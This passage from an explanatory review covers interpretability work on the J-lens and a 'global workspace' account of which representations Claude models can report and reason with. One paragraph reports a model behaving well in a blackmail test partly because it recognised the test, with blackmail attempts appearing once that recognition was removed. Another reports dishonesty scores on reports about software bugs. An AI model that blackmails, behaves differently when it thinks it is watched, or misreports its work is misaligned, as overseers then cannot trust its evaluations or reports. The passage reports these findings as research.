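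Qwen2.5 7B answered 26.3% of these questions correctly when they were posed as ordinary yes-or-no questions, and 98.8% when it chose between an arrow from the cause to the effect and one in the opposite direction. This fits the idea that the model encodes a causal direction but fails to use it when answering yes-or-no questions. But choosing an arrow may be an easier task, because a model could know that smoking affects cancer, and not the reverse, without having registered that smoking prevents cancer in this world.

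Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the question format partly confounds the probe's labels, so they wrote stricter questions to separate direct causes from common causes and correlations. On the main set, the probe and Qwen2.5 14B's yes-or-no answers were both right every time, so the gap disappeared. A probe trained on one wording averaged only 67.2% accuracy on others. The study is therefore better evidence that a yes-or-no score can understate a model's abilities than that the model has a specific answer it cannot express.

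### A small set of representations for report and reasoning

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers a more general account of which encoded information a model can use. It draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that specialised automatic systems do most of the brain's processing. In this theory, only a small selection of information reaches a shared "workspace" that many systems can read, and people can report and reason with that selection.

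The researchers looked for a counterpart in Claude models with the J-lens, the method behind the spider and France swaps described earlier. At each layer ℓ, a matrix J_ℓ records how a small change to an activation affects the final-layer state, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The lens reads an activation h as

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓh))

where W is the unembedding matrix and norm rescales the vector. Each row of WJ_ℓ is the direction for one word or other token. The researchers call the activations that a small number of these directions can produce, usually no more than 25 at once, the J-space. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations at any layer.

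#### Reporting and controlling a concept

To test what the model could report, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the representation of each concept into a J-space part, which typically accounted for 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder. They then swapped one concept for another in each part separately, at equal strength. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%, and in none when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

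The model could also change the contents of the J-space when instructed to. When the researchers asked it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens decoded "orange" from its activations. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens decoded "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". A concept still left some trace when they told the model to ignore it, but it almost never appeared when the prompt did not mention it.

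#### The length of a line of text

An experiment on line breaks shows how a model can use the same information without it being in the J-space. Language models track how many characters a line contains so that they can break the next one at a similar length. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage with three different tasks and applied a swap that changed any length in the forties to the matching length in the sixties.

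| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | none | line break stayed in the same place |
| State the line's length | at 20 positions | "46" became "65" |
| Give the first letter of the length | at more than 20 positions | "F" became "S" |

The pattern held across 11 passages. All three tasks require the length, but the model represents it in the J-space only when it has to report the length or do something further with it. A researcher who looked only in the J-space while the model continued the passage would wrongly conclude that the model was not tracking length.

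#### Removing the J-space

The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. Accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell from near-perfect to almost zero with the most extensive removal. Performance on translation, summarising and completing analogies fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The removal had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment or finding an answer in a passage. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, perhaps because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in the J-space.

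A narrower removal tested whether a model behaves well in safety evaluations partly because it recognises them as tests. In a blackmail scenario similar to the one Sofroniew and colleagues used, the J-lens detected words such as "fake" and "fictional" in Sonnet 4.5's activations. Removing the directions for these and related words cut the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test was therefore one reason the model behaved well, though it still declined to attempt blackmail in most runs after the removal.

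### Objections to the workspace account

J-lens directions are by construction the ones that most affect a model's output, so we would expect changing them to change its reports. The same concern applies to directions that DAS or causal probes select for their effects. The results on questions with unstated middle steps are harder to dismiss, because the method did not select directions for their effect on those questions.

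Anthropic also invited and published replies from outside researchers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning, but are less sure that these form a single system. Representations useful for arithmetic and for fiction, for example, might affect the model through separate mechanisms and have little influence on one another. The J-lens would find both, because both can affect the words the model produces.

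The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from a set of attention heads that pass J-space content from token to token. When the researchers disabled the top 1% of these heads, the model reported injected concepts 9% of the time, down from 54%, while its next-word prediction changed at only 5% of positions. Butlin and colleagues consider this evidence inconclusive because the scores used to select the heads are averages and the heads may carry only parts of the J-space.

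Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory in neuroscience, point out that information should enter a workspace either fully or not at all. The researchers added an experiment to test this, blending the input vectors for two countries. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the activations settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still see important differences between the network and the brain, which sustains the contents of its workspace through feedback loops that a transformer lacks.

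The J-lens limits what the study can find. It has one direction per token, so it may miss a concept that takes several tokens to name. It also outputs only a list, so a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has the legs or that there are eight of them. The researchers acknowledge that the workspace may have a relational structure their method cannot detect. The conceptual subspace that Xu and colleagues found, by contrast, is defined by the relations among objects.

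### Whether the workspace explains unused structure

The workspace account suggests why models fail to apply the grid. A model may build the layout through routine processing, which is enough to continue the walk, but not put it into the form needed to apply an unfamiliar rule. Stating the coordinates would help because it gives the model the positions as words and numbers.

But a model does not always use what is in its J-space. In the experiment described earlier, the lens could read a passage's language in the J-space, but swapping it did not change the model's continuation. The account therefore needs a way to predict which tasks will use the J-space, and the researchers say they have no general way to do this. They call tasks that don't use it "automatic", and suggest that independence from the J-space could even define the term. If it did, calling a task automatic would not explain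 why it doesn't use the J-space.

A simpler explanation is that the structure forms too late in the network to be used. A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, at the current token or a previous one. Lepori and colleagues chose the length of their walks based on how well the last and third-to-last layers reflected the layout. If the grid becomes clear only that late, almost no layers remain to apply a rule to it. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making the structure available to earlier layers, or training aimed at the problem, might help.

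One experiment in the workspace study suggests that training can change what a model uses. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. On tasks without interruptions, its average dishonesty score in reports about software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the J-lens directions for words such as "honestly" and "ethical" raised the score to 0.22. Learning to express the principles in one context had led the model to use them in another, but this result may not extend to structures such as the layout of a grid, which are very different from general principles.

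An experimenter could test the workspace explanation directly on Gemma 3 4B, one of the models that failed to apply the grid, because Zahedi and colleagues have already used the J-lens on it. The experimenter would give the model the same rule twice, once after a walk and once after a list of coordinates, and look for the queried word's position in the J-space. If the position appears only after the list, and swapping it for another position changes the answer, the workspace account would explain the failure well. If the position appears in both cases but affects the answer in only one, the failure must come from how later layers read the J-space. If it appears in neither, the lens may be unable to detect positions on a grid, and the experimenter would need to patch the grid subspace itself.
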